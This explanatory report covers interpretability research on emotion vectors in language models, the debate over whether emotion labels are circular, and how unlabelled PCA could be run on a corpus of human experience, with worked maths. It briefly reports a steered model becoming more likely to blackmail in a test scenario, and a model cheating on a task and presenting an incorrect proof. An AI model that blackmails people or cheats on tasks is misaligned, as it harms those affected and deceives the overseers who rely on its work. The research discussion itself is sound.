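# Finding the main directions of variation in a language model's activations on unlabelled text about human experience

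## Activations, directions and the case for leaving out labels

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on one. The model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and calculates its prediction from those lists. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside these models, try to find which patterns in the numbers go with which properties of the text.

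Researchers usually start from a human concept. They pick a word such as "fear", collect texts that illustrate it, and look for what the activations of those texts have in common. They can also start without a concept, by running a wide range of unsorted human writing through the model and computing the directions along which the activations differ most. The standard tool for this is principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical technique from 1901. The directions may match familiar ideas or nothing that has a name. The choice between the two approaches became actively disputed in 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a study of emotion concepts inside one of its models.

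### From a sentence to its activations

A language model given the sentence "She read the letter twice and put it away." first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This sentence might become ten tokens, one for each of the nine words and one for the full stop. The model then uses a lookup table to replace each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download, each vector has 4,096 entries, according to *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026).

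At this stage the vector for "letter" is the same whether the text concerns the post or the alphabet. The layers change that. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes the ten vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in this model), and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something from "letter". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the same two additions, which in symbols, for the token at position $i$ and layer $\ell$, are

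$$\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \text{attn}_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{mlp}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

(Real models also rescale the vectors along the way.) Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and usually record activations there. An activation is the model's list of numbers for one token at one layer. The ten tokens give 40,960 numbers at one layer and about 1.3 million across all 32 layers.

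An activation's 4,096 numbers are too many to interpret one by one, and a single entry seldom means much alone, so researchers work with directions. A direction is a vector of length one. An activation's position along it, called its projection, is a single number, found by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation (7, 1) is far from (3, 4) but has the same projection, because the two differ only at right angles to the direction, and a projection does not capture differences at right angles to its direction.

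A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and can use, such as the text being in French or the speaker being frightened. Many features seem to correspond to directions, and an activation's projection onto such a direction measures how strongly the feature is present. But geometry alone cannot show that the model uses a given direction, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, sensibly calls features "hypotheses about variables used by the model". A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a popular tool for finding candidate features, is a small network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them.

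PCA, by contrast, uses no labels. The activations from a large body of text form a cloud of points in 4,096 dimensions. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction in which the cloud is most spread out. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. PCA finds whatever varies most, which could be the mood of the writing but could just as well be its language or punctuation.

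This report also uses two terms from psychology, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). In the scheme that the interpretability company Goodfire describes in *the shape of stories inside neural networks*, anger and sadness both have negative valence, but anger has high arousal and sadness has low arousal. Happiness has positive valence and high arousal. Psychologists have several competing schemes, and this one is popular largely because it is simple.

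### How to build an emotion vector

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) started the dispute with *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They set out to find one direction for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of Anthropic's leading models.

They had the model itself write 12 one-paragraph stories for each emotion word on each of 100 topics (a neighbour wants to install a fence; an athlete has to switch positions), or 205,200 stories in total. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the model had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. To check the stories, the team read ten for each of thirty emotions.

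They then ran the stories back through the model, recorded the residual stream, and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Averaging again over all the stories for emotion $e$ gives a mean vector $\mu_e$. From this they subtracted the average across emotions:

$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \mu_k.$$

The subtraction is the main step. The "afraid" and "proud" stories have the same topics, the same author and similar lengths, so subtracting largely removes what they share and leaves how the "afraid" stories differ from the stories in general. The team also removed the main components of variation in emotionally neutral text. They call the result an emotion vector.

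### The circularity objection

*The Anthropic Problem*, a blog essay written in response, objects that if researchers calibrate an instrument to human emotions and use it on a system trained on human text, they will find human emotion patterns. The argument's two premises are worth considering separately because only one is about the method.

The method starts from human emotion words and yields a vector for practically any word, because the average activations for two different sets of stories always differ at least slightly. The 171 words used were therefore bound to produce 171 vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues are open about this. They expect the same method to extract many other concepts, such as hunger and physical soreness, and disclaim any "unique status" for emotions. *The Concept Is Not the State*, an essay by a writer with a background in affective science (the study of emotion),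 argues that the researchers "rediscovered their own taxonomy". It compares the method with forced-choice experiments on people. Different cultures appear to agree closely on discrete emotions when participants pick from a list of labels, but when participants supply their own words, much of that agreement disappears and broad dimensions such as valence and arousal remain.

The emotion vectors also depend partly on who wrote the stories. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method for two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and ran each model on stories written by both. With Gemma's stories, the second axis among the emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of arousal at up to 0.45. With Apertus's stories, the correlation was at most 0.21, whichever model processed them.

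The other premise is that the model learned from human text. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that such text already contains a rich geometry of emotion concepts. A model that compresses it may simply inherit the relations among fear, anger, joy and shame. Sofroniew and colleagues partly agree. They found that valence and arousal are the main axes among their vectors, but did not think this surprising, because a simple program for turning text into vectors might show similar structure if run on the stories, or on the emotion words alone.

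Together, the premises imply that a match would turn up whether or not emotion words are the best description of what the model computes. Finding a match is therefore weak evidence that they are the best description, even if the match is real.

Peiris (2026) states this objection most precisely, in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, describes the vectors as a projection of a richer space onto 171 axes that people chose. The projection loses anything at right angles to all of those axes, just as the example above lost the difference between (3, 4) and (7, 1). The 171 vectors sum to zero by construction, so they span at most 170 dimensions. In a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B, that would leave at least 3,926 dimensions uncovered. This count doesn't show how much of the variance is lost, and Peiris allows that the emotion axes might hold a large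 fraction of it or a small one.

Peiris also suggests that the vectors may instead pick up features of a situation, such as how many options remain, how likely it is that someone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. People use the language of desperation to describe situations with few options, so a "desperate" vector would respond to those situations even if desperation were not the variable the model uses. Anthropic's published report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, contains a case that fits both accounts. The "desperate" signal rose while the model was failing at a task and fell once it found a way to proceed, even when that way was a cheat. The fall could mean that an emotion subsided or that the model's situation changed from having no way to proceed to having one.

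Peiris favours the situational account, partly because the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose in one episode as the model presented an incorrect proof. That seems weak evidence, since people are regularly pleased with incorrect proofs. The stronger point is that most of the published experiments would give the same results under either account.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026) make a related but separate criticism in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* They argue that the vectors are semantic representations of emotion concepts and not working emotional states, because nothing in the model narrows its attention or speeds up its decisions as fear does in a person. They may well be right, but "fear" could still be the correct name for the concept.

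### What the reply settles

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had addressed this objection in the original study. They ran the vectors over large collections of documents and chat logs unrelated to the stories, and the passages with the highest projections did illustrate the right emotions. They also varied only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller. As the dose increased to dangerous levels, the projection on "afraid" rose and the projection on "calm" fell, which is hard to explain by vocabulary.

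Passing this test counts for quite a lot, because a direction can fail it, and one did. The same team trained a classifier to recognise which of 15 emotions a speaker had, using dialogues in which the speakers sometimes hid the emotion or talked about something else. On held-out dialogues it was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, against about 7% for guessing. But on natural documents, the top passages had little discernible emotional content and the projections were very low. The team concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of its training data. The emotion vectors also came from labelled data, but they passed the test.

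The rest of the reply is that the vectors change behaviour. Adding the "desperate" vector to the model's activations, for instance, made it more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario. Such results need controls, because any large enough change to the activations will disturb a model somehow. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports such controls for three models that handle images as well as text. Random vectors of the same length as the emotion vectors did not reproduce their selective effect, and neither did vectors at right angles to them.

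Removal experiments suggest a more modest role for emotion directions. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built eight emotion directions in two small Qwen2.5 models and deleted them while the models sorted tweets into positive and negative. Accuracy dropped by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than after random deletions of matched size. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, which were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Khan and colleagues rightly decline to infer "a uniquely emotional mechanism", because the directions may matter only through the positive-or-negative information they share with many other directions.

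The reply refutes the strong version of the objection, which is that the vectors are an artefact of the stories and have no effect on the model. It does little to answer the claim that emotion words may be the wrong axes. Moving activations along a direction can change what the model does even if that direction isn't one of the main ones along which its activations vary. In its summary of *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic defends the human vocabulary on practical grounds, arguing that "desperate" points at a measurable pattern with consequences and that people who refuse to use such words may miss important behaviour. This is a fair defence of using the words, but it isn't evidence about which directions one would find without them.

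### The procedure without labels

*The Concept Is Not the State* calls for that test, an analysis that does not begin with a predetermined vocabulary. *The Anthropic Problem* also argues that categories should emerge from the data, although it is referring to observations of how models behave. Applying the idea to activations takes five steps.

1. **Gather text.** Collect a wide range of human writing about experience, and attach no categories to it.
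2. **Record.** Run each text through the model and store its activations at a chosen layer, usually boiled down to one vector per text, for example by averaging over tokens.
3. **Centre.** Subtract the average of the whole collection, so that each vector shows how its text departs from the typical one.
4. **Find the axes.** Use PCA to compute the directions of greatest variance, in order.
5. **Interpret.** Read the texts at both ends of an axis, propose what separates them, and test the proposal on new texts.

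Researchers name the axes only in the last step, after the axes are fixed. If valence and arousal were still the leading axes in texts that nobody had chosen for their emotion, the circularity objection would be much weaker. Emotion words would look more like a convenient description imposed on the activations if the leading axes were something else, such as formality or whether a danger can be escaped.

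People most hope to find an axis whose two ends a reader can tell apart although no existing word describes the difference. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines form different concepts. They have a precedent from chess, where earlier researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters.

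Leaving out labels solves only part of the problem. It removes the emotion words from the method, but the model still learned from human text, and someone still has to choose which texts to run. The person interpreting the results is not neutral either. Hewitt and colleagues warn that researchers want to see human-like concepts in networks and also "want to see exciting unsupervised structure", which an unlabelled analysis offers.

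Nobody appears to have published all five steps on a broad corpus of human experience, so the evidence has to come from studies that share some of them. *Functional Subspace* applies PCA to the residual streams of six models and finds that 30 components account for 40% to 90% of the variance, in spaces of roughly 5,000 dimensions. However, it used prompts for testing how models learn from examples, and a few dominant components may have nothing to do with meaning.

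## What "a broad corpus of human experience" means and how activations are recorded on it

PCA finds the main directions of variation in whatever activations a researcher gives it. If the model reads only restaurant reviews, PCA will find how its activations vary across restaurant reviews. A claim about human experience in general needs a broader corpus, or collection of texts. It also depends on small decisions about how to record the activations, which can matter as much as the choice of corpus.

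### What the corpus should cover

Here, a text is about human experience if it describes what happened to someone or what it was like. A broad corpus would include accounts of events, bodily states such as pain and hunger, relationships, work and loss. It would also include many accounts of boredom, because people are often bored.

Researchers should use this list to check the finished corpus, not to pick the texts. If they select equal numbers of happy and sad accounts, valence will probably be one of the leading axes because of that choice. Searching for emotion words has a similar effect, and so does asking a language model to pick out "vivid" accounts, which selects for arousal. It is safer to choose sources by date, country and medium, and to sample at random within each. Those criteria are still related to how people felt, since a diary's date and country can place it in a war, but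 researchers can use them without deciding in advance which differences between experiences matter.

### Candidate sources

The web is by far the largest source. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and by format. Personal blogs make up 22.9% of it, or roughly 46 billion tokens, and comment sections another 8.3%. That is far more writing about people's lives than PCA requires. But the corpus also contains product pages (11.5%) and pages that mostly list other pages (7.9%), and only 4.8% of it is mainly about family, friends, relationships or community.

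Sofroniew and colleagues combined Common Corpus and parts of The Pile, two large public text collections, with two sets of chat logs to get varied text for checking their emotion vectors. Such a mixture is broad, but a lot of it has nothing to do with human experience.

Books contain longer accounts, many of them fictional. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examines who writes the text that developers commonly use for training. In Books3, a large set of apparently pirated e-books, the most common authors are American and British writers, especially of romance, mysteries and children's books. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

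Reddit comments are also short and often refer to something elsewhere in the thread. GoEmotions, a popular dataset, pairs them with emotion labels. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) uses the 36,308 training comments that have exactly one label. Of these, 12,823 are labelled "neutral" and only 39, about one in 930, are labelled "grief". Discarding the labels doesn't change these proportions, so PCA is unlikely to find an axis that has much to do with grief.

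Some researchers have asked people directly for their experiences. In *HappyDB*, Asai, Evensen and colleagues (2018) collected 100,922 "happy moments", averaging about 20 words, from 10,843 paid online workers, 86% of them in the United States. In *Recollection versus Imagination*, Sap, Horvitz and colleagues built a dataset called Hippocorpus. They asked US workers to write 15 to 25 sentences about a memorable event from the past six months, and got 2,779 stories of about 300 words. Microsoft (2023) distributes the whole dataset, including demographic data on the writers, as a 9.9-megabyte file.

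What people write depends heavily on the question. HappyDB leaves out unhappy moments by design, so valence can hardly be its main axis, and Hippocorpus must have few dull events. Smaller details of the request matter too. In a trial batch of 300 moments, Asai and colleagues put five examples in the instructions, and workers used words from the examples 213 times, compared with 126 times in a batch without them. They dropped the examples. Food came up in 19.2% of moments when the question was about the past 24 hours and in 13.1% when it was about the past three months. Workers also misspelled "daughter" more often than "son", so deleting every moment with a spelling mistake would have made sons look like a greater source of joy than daughters.

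Invented accounts may be a poor way to fill the gaps, although a language model can write any number of them. For Hippocorpus, Sap and colleagues gave summaries of the true stories to other workers, who wrote 2,756 imagined stories on the same subjects. The imagined stories had fewer concrete events and more emotion words, and each sentence was easier to predict from the ones before it. Sap, Jafarpour and colleagues (2022), in *Imagined versus Remembered Stories*, confirmed the difference in predictability with GPT-3, a much larger language model. They also found a shift in the same direction when people retold their own true stories some months later. People wrote all of these stories, so the results do not directly cover those written by a language model. But a plausible story about an event evidently differs from an account by someone who was there, and emotion vectors come from plausible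 stories.

Diaries and oral histories would fill some of the gaps. Diarists write on dull days as well as memorable ones, and interviewers can record people who would never write anything down. But most diaries stay private, those that survive tend to come from people with schooling and spare time, and the interviewer's questions shape what an oral history covers. Speech transcripts of all kinds make up 2.5% of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted.

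### Weighting the sources is a form of labelling

No single source is enough, so researchers have to combine several and decide how much of each to use. PCA responds directly to those proportions. Suppose that a share $p$ of the texts belongs to one group, such as writing about family and friends, and that the group's average activation lies a distance $d$ from the average of all the other texts. Along the line between the two averages, the difference between the groups contributes

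$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

to the variance. At 4.8%, the share in the web corpus, this comes to $0.046\,d^2$. At 50% it is $0.25\,d^2$, more than five times as much. A difference that had been a minor component could become the first one, although nothing about the model has changed.

Many researchers will download a corpus already filtered for quality, so they will not set the proportions themselves. Wettig and colleagues measured how two popular filters change the mix. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps pages with a high score for educational value, cuts the share about social life from 4.8% to 1.3% and raises science and technology from 4.1% to 15.8%. By the formula above, the first change reduces that group's contribution to the variance by a factor of about 3.6. DCLM-fasttext, which keeps text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, raises comment sections from 8.3% to 12.4%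 and creative writing from 1.9% to 5.4%, while FineWeb-Edu cuts both. PCA would probably give different axes on the two filters' outputs.

Quality filters also favour some writers over others. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter, which scores web pages by their resemblance to books, Wikipedia and popular web articles, and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Among opinion pieces, first- or second-person pronouns lowered the score by about 5 percentage points, and pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. A corpus of human experience needs first-person writing about everyday subjects such as meals, which this filter tends to score lower.

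Even without a filter, differences in topic may obscure other differences in the text. Wettig and colleagues also grouped their web pages automatically, using vectors from a small text-embedding model. The 24 groups matched topic much better than format, at 0.46 against 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a language model's activations follow the same pattern, their leading components on a broad corpus may separate topics, such as illness and football, before they separate anything about what life is like. Researchers could balance the topics to prevent this, but then they would be choosing categories again.

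No way of weighting the texts in the corpus is neutral, but researchers can publish the weights they used and repeat the analysis with different ones. A component that appears across these repeats is more likely to reflect the model than the mix of texts.

Reweighting can't recover experience that nobody wrote down. Infants don't write, people seldom write during the worst hours of an illness, and many adults cannot write or have no reason to. Those who do write leave out what is shameful or too routine to mention. A model that learned from text has much the same gaps, so even a perfect corpus might reveal little about how it represents these experiences.

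### The same analysis on two sets of stories

Van der Ben and colleagues provide the best direct test of how far the axes depend on the corpus. They ran Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on stories by both models. Each model wrote 1,539 stories, nine per emotion, and the team repeated the analysis at nearly every layer. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer between the first two components of the emotion vectors and human ratings of the emotion words.

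| Model | Author of the stories | PC1 and valence | PC2 and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 (layer 23) | 0.21 (layer 1) |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 (layer 31) | 0.45 (layer 26) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 (layer 13) | 0.20 (layer 40) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 (layer 16) | 0.43 (layer 36) |

The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are 0.81 and 0.66. Valence appears in all four combinations. Arousal is much less stable. PC2 accounts for about 20% of the variation in the arousal ratings when the correlation is 0.45, but only about 4% when it is 0.21. The gap appears in both models, so it probably comes from the stories rather than from a model processing text it wrote itself.

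Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, but they have not checked. The stories average about 215 words for Apertus and 144 for Gemma, and averaging over a longer story may dilute its most intense moments. Each emotion has only nine stories, compared with the 1,200 used for each of Claude's vectors. The table shows the best of 31 or 40 layers for each combination, so every result looks better than it would at a typical layer.

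The two sets cover the same emotions and use the same prompt. Diaries and Reddit comments differ from each other far more than these two sets do, so the second axis found on diaries might have little in common with the one found on Reddit comments.

### From a text to a vector

After collecting the texts, a researcher has to choose between a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a chat model, which has been trained further to act as an assistant. A base model processes a diary entry as a document to continue. If the entry arrives as a user's message, a chat model also has to work out a reply, and this can affect the activations. Sofroniew and colleagues recorded Claude's activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, for twelve messages on subjects from a child's first steps to a break-in. All twelve activated the "loving" vector, which fits Claude's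 tendency to reply with empathy, so the result is more informative about Claude than about events such as break-ins.

Instructions in the prompt also change the activations. Iyer and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model. They clustered the activations of the Reddit comments without using the 28 labels, then scored how well the clusters matched the labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The highest score from any layer was 0.106 with the comment alone and 0.171 with a prompt that asked for the emotion in the comment.

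They also used the emotion prompt to compare three ways of pooling, or reducing a text's many activations to one vector. The activation at the final position scored 0.171, the average over the comment's tokens 0.045, and the average over the whole prompt 0.042. With four broad sentiment classes instead of the 28 labels, the scores were 0.129, 0.010 and 0.003, respectively.

The prompt and the final position were sensible choices for a study of emotion labels, but they are probably poor choices for finding axes without labels. The prompt reintroduces the label, and the final position comes just before the model's one-word answer, so emotion is bound to figure heavily in the activation there. The low score for averaging doesn't count against it here, because it means that the averages differ mainly in something other than emotion, which an unlabelled analysis would try to identify. However,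 the comparison covers only one model and leaves out averaging without a prompt, the natural choice for such an analysis.

Whether PC1 tracks valence can depend on the choice of layer. When Gemma-4-E4B processed its own stories, the correlation between PC1 and valence was 0.83 at layer 16 and 0.14 at layer 17. When Apertus-8B processed the same stories, the correlation rose from 0.20 at layer 20 to 0.72 at layer 22. Gemma's later layers probably still represented valence, because van der Ben and colleagues found that the overall arrangement of the 171 vectors stayed similar throughout. Some other difference seems to have overtaken valence as the direction of greatest variance. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude. The equivalent in Gemma-4-E4B is layer 28, where the correlation was 0.10, so a good layer in one model can be a poor one in another.

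Then there is the question of whether to run PCA on tokens or on texts. A 300-word story gives roughly 400 activations at each layer. Write $h_{d,t}$ for the activation at token $t$ of text $d$, $\bar h_d$ for the average over that text's $T_d$ tokens, and $\bar h$ for the average over all $N$ tokens in the corpus. The total variance then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d,t}\lVert h_{d,t}-\bar h\rVert^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_d T_d\,\lVert\bar h_d-\bar h\rVert^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d,t}\lVert h_{d,t}-\bar h_d\rVert^2.$$

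PCA on tokens covers both the variance between texts and the variance within them, which includes a lot of grammar, such as the difference between a comma and a noun. PCA on the texts' average activations covers only the variance between texts, so it brings out whatever stays constant through a text, such as its language, topic and style.

Averaging activations over a text weakens the signal from brief episodes. If a moment of panic takes up 40 of 400 tokens, and the rest of the story has no projection on the panic direction, averaging cuts the projection to a tenth. This could happen in practice, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors responded mostly at the parts of a story where a character's emotion shows. Averaging also blends characters, so a patient's fear and a nurse's calm may partly cancel out. Using the final token's activation avoids this dilution, since attention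 lets that token draw on the whole text, but the activation also depends on what is likely to come next. After a full stop, it may reflect the start of a new sentence more than the story.

Whichever method they use, researchers should leave out the first token, because its activation is often enormous whatever the text says.

Passage length matters because an average over fewer tokens is noisier. If tokens were independent, an average over 20 would have 15 times the variance of an average over 300. In a mixture of HappyDB and Hippocorpus, the averages for the short texts would scatter much more widely, and the leading components might mostly describe that scatter. The real ratio is smaller because neighbouring tokens are far from independent. Using passages of equal length removes most of the problem.

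### A recording protocol

The steps below are one reasonable set of choices for an open model whose activations have about 4,000 entries. The exact numbers are judgement calls.

1. Choose at least four sources that differ in medium and in who writes them, such as unfiltered blogs, recalled stories, diaries and interview transcripts. Sample at random within each, without emotion words, sentiment scores or quality filters, and write down each source's share.
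2. Remove duplicates and website clutter such as menus, but keep texts with bad spelling or grammar. Take the opening 300 tokens of each text, and aim for about 50,000 passages. Analyse collections of very short texts separately.
3. Read a few hundred passages and compare them with the list of what the corpus should cover. If boredom is missing, add a whole source where it is likely to occur, and not a handful of boring texts.
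4. Run the passages through a base model as plain text, with no instructions or chat formatting. Repeat with the matching chat model if the question is about assistants.
5. Record the residual stream at every fourth layer or so. Storing every token takes about 120 gigabytes per layer at two bytes per number, so it may be more practical to do this for a random subset and save only pooled vectors for the rest.
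6. For each passage, average the activations from the 50th token onward. Save the final token's activation as a second version, and run the later analysis on both.
7. Keep a separate record of each passage's source, date, language and author, where known. PCA should not use this information, but it will show later whether a component merely separates blogs from interviews.
8. Repeat the analysis with equal shares for all sources, and then with each source left out in turn. Set aside any component that appears only under one weighting or at one layer.

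## Variance, and how the principal directions are computed

The recording protocol produces a table with one row for each passage and one column for each coordinate, perhaps 50,000 rows by 4,096 columns. PCA reduces the table to an ordered list of directions, with a variance for each. The calculation is routine, but it is harder to decide how to scale the activations beforehand and how many directions to trust afterwards.

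### From a table to a direction

Write $h_1,\dots,h_n$ for the activations of $n$ passages, each with $d$ entries. Their mean $\bar h$ is the average activation, and their covariance matrix is

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^\top .$$

This is a $d\times d$ grid of numbers. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is positive if coordinates $j$ and $k$ tend to be above their averages in the same passages. (Many programs divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which changes no direction and no share of variance.)

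The covariance matrix $C$ gives the variance along every direction, not just along the coordinate axes. For a unit vector $w$, the projections of the activations onto $w$ have variance $w^\top C w$. PC1 is the $w$ that maximizes this variance.

To find it, one needs the eigenvectors of $C$. An eigenvector is a vector $v$ that the matrix stretches without turning, so that $Cv=\lambda v$. The stretching factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. A covariance matrix has $d$ eigenvectors of length one at right angles to each other, numbered here from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, use calculus to prove that PC1 is the top eigenvector, but there is also a shorter argument. Any unit vector is a mixture $w=\sum_k a_k v_k$ of the eigenvectors, with squared weights $a_k^2$ that add up to 1. Therefore

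$$w^\top C w=\sum_k a_k^2\,\lambda_k\le\lambda_1 .$$

The middle expression is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest one, $\lambda_1$. It equals $\lambda_1$ when all the weight is on $v_1$. Repeating the argument for directions at right angles to $v_1$ gives $v_2$, and so on.

Each eigenvalue is the variance along its component, and the eigenvalues sum to the total variance, so component $k$ has a share of $\lambda_k/\sum_j\lambda_j$. Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate this with nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. PC1 accounts for 78.8% of the variance and weights all nine measurements with the same sign, so it describes the overall size of a tooth. PC2 accounts for 16.7% and contrasts length with height and width, so it describes shape. Jolliffe and Cadima could interpret the components from their weights because each measurement has a name. Researchers studying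 a language model have to read the passages at the poles instead, since the model's coordinates are unnamed.

A direction's share of the variance does not determine how important it is to the model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured the share of the variance at one layer that lay along directions trained to separate true statements from false ones, on seven tasks. In three of the tasks, the truth direction had about 1% or less of the variance, while the highest-variance direction at right angles to it had between 28% and 36%. In another task, the truth direction had 29%. PCA would probably have ranked the truth direction near the top in that task and far down in the other three.

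### An example by hand

Suppose that eight passages have activations with only two entries. After subtracting the mean, the activations are (3, 2), (3, 0), (1, 2), (1, 0) and the negatives of these four. The average square of the first entry is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5. For the second entry it is (4 + 0 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2, and the average product of the two entries is (6 + 0 + 2 + 0)/4 = 2. The covariance matrix is therefore

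$$C=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $C$ solve $(5-\lambda)(2-\lambda)-4=0$, or $\lambda^2-7\lambda+6=0$, which gives 6 and 1. The eigenvector for 6 points along (2, 1), since multiplying (2, 1) by $C$ gives (12, 6). PC1 is therefore about 27° from the first axis and accounts for 6/7, or 86%, of the variance. PC2 points along (1, −2) and accounts for the other 14%.

Now multiply the second entry of every activation by 3. The covariance matrix becomes

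$$\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\6&18\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about 20.3 and 2.7, and PC1 turns to about 69°. In terms of the original entries, PC1 used to give the first entry twice the weight of the second. It now gives the second entry nearly eight times the weight of the first. The passages also change places. (3, 0) used to have a higher projection than (1, 2), and now it has a lower one, so someone reading the passages at the positive pole would see them in a different order and might choose a different name.

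### Why the scale of a direction is partly arbitrary

With teeth, the cure is to use the same unit for every measurement. Activations have no units, and Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that variance "is not an intrinsic quantity to a network's behavior". Suppose that a layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix of weights $W$. For any matrix $D$ that stretches some directions and can be undone,

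$$Wh=(WD^{-1})(Dh).$$

Tripling a network's activations along one direction and dividing the weights that read from that direction by 3 would leave its outputs exactly the same, but PCA would give different components.

In a real transformer, this freedom is more limited because a normalisation step divides the activation by a measure of its overall size before each layer reads the residual stream. Tripling one direction changes that size, so the altered model would not behave exactly as before. Still, training does not set a direction's scale by how much it matters, and a layer with large weights can rely heavily on a small signal.

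*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) notes that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes, so rotating the whole stream does not affect what it represents. Applying the same rotation to every activation also rotates the principal components, but leaves the eigenvalues and projections unchanged.

Burns and colleagues tested an alternative to variance. They had models process questions with each of two opposite answers attached, took the difference between the two activations, and looked for a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones without using labels. One method used PC1, and the other looked for a direction along which the projections form two clusters with low variance relative to the total, a ratio that does not depend on the direction's scale. Across five models, average accuracy was 70.1% with PC1 and 70.2% with the ratio.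 In a sixth model, T0, which they left out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the test datasets, PC1 reached 65.3% and the ratio 79.0%. The methods differ in more than their treatment of scale, but these results show that similar accuracy on some models does not guarantee similar accuracy on another.

### Centring, standardising, whitening and length normalisation

Researchers can rescale activations in several ways before running PCA. The table shows the result of each for the eight passages, first with their original activations and then with the second entry of each activation tripled. The first row shows the result without centring, assuming the average activation is originally (0, 10).

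| Preparation | What it does | PC1 and its share | With the second entry tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps the mean | 89°, 95% | 90°, 99% |
| Centring | Subtracts the mean | 27°, 86% | 69°, 88% |
| Standardising | Centres, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation | 45°, 82% | 45°, 82% |
| Whitening | Centres, then gives every component a variance of 1 | No PC1: all directions tie | No PC1: all directions tie |
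| Centring, then length normalisation | Divides each centred activation by its own length | 22°, 81% | 34°, 65% |

Centring is essential because without it, PC1 mostly points from zero towards the average activation, and its large share of the total doesn't measure how passages differ. The problem may be limited to PC1, since Jolliffe and Cadima report that many of the other components often resemble those of a centred analysis.

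Standardising removes the effect of stretching a coordinate but not of stretching other directions, so it only partly answers Burns and colleagues. It also makes the result depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the eight activations so that their axes were PC1 and PC2, then standardising, would give both axes a variance of 1 and leave no direction of greatest variance. If the residual stream's axes are arbitrary, this is a serious drawback. Standardising also enlarges coordinates that hardly vary. It is most useful for checking whether a few extreme coordinates are responsible for a component.

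Whitening removes exactly the differences in variance that PCA looks for, but it can be useful with a second corpus. A researcher could whiten the activations using the covariance matrix $C_{\text{ref}}$ of reference texts, such as encyclopedia articles, and then run PCA on the accounts of human experience. The first component would maximise

$$\frac{w^\top C\,w}{w^\top C_{\text{ref}}\,w},$$

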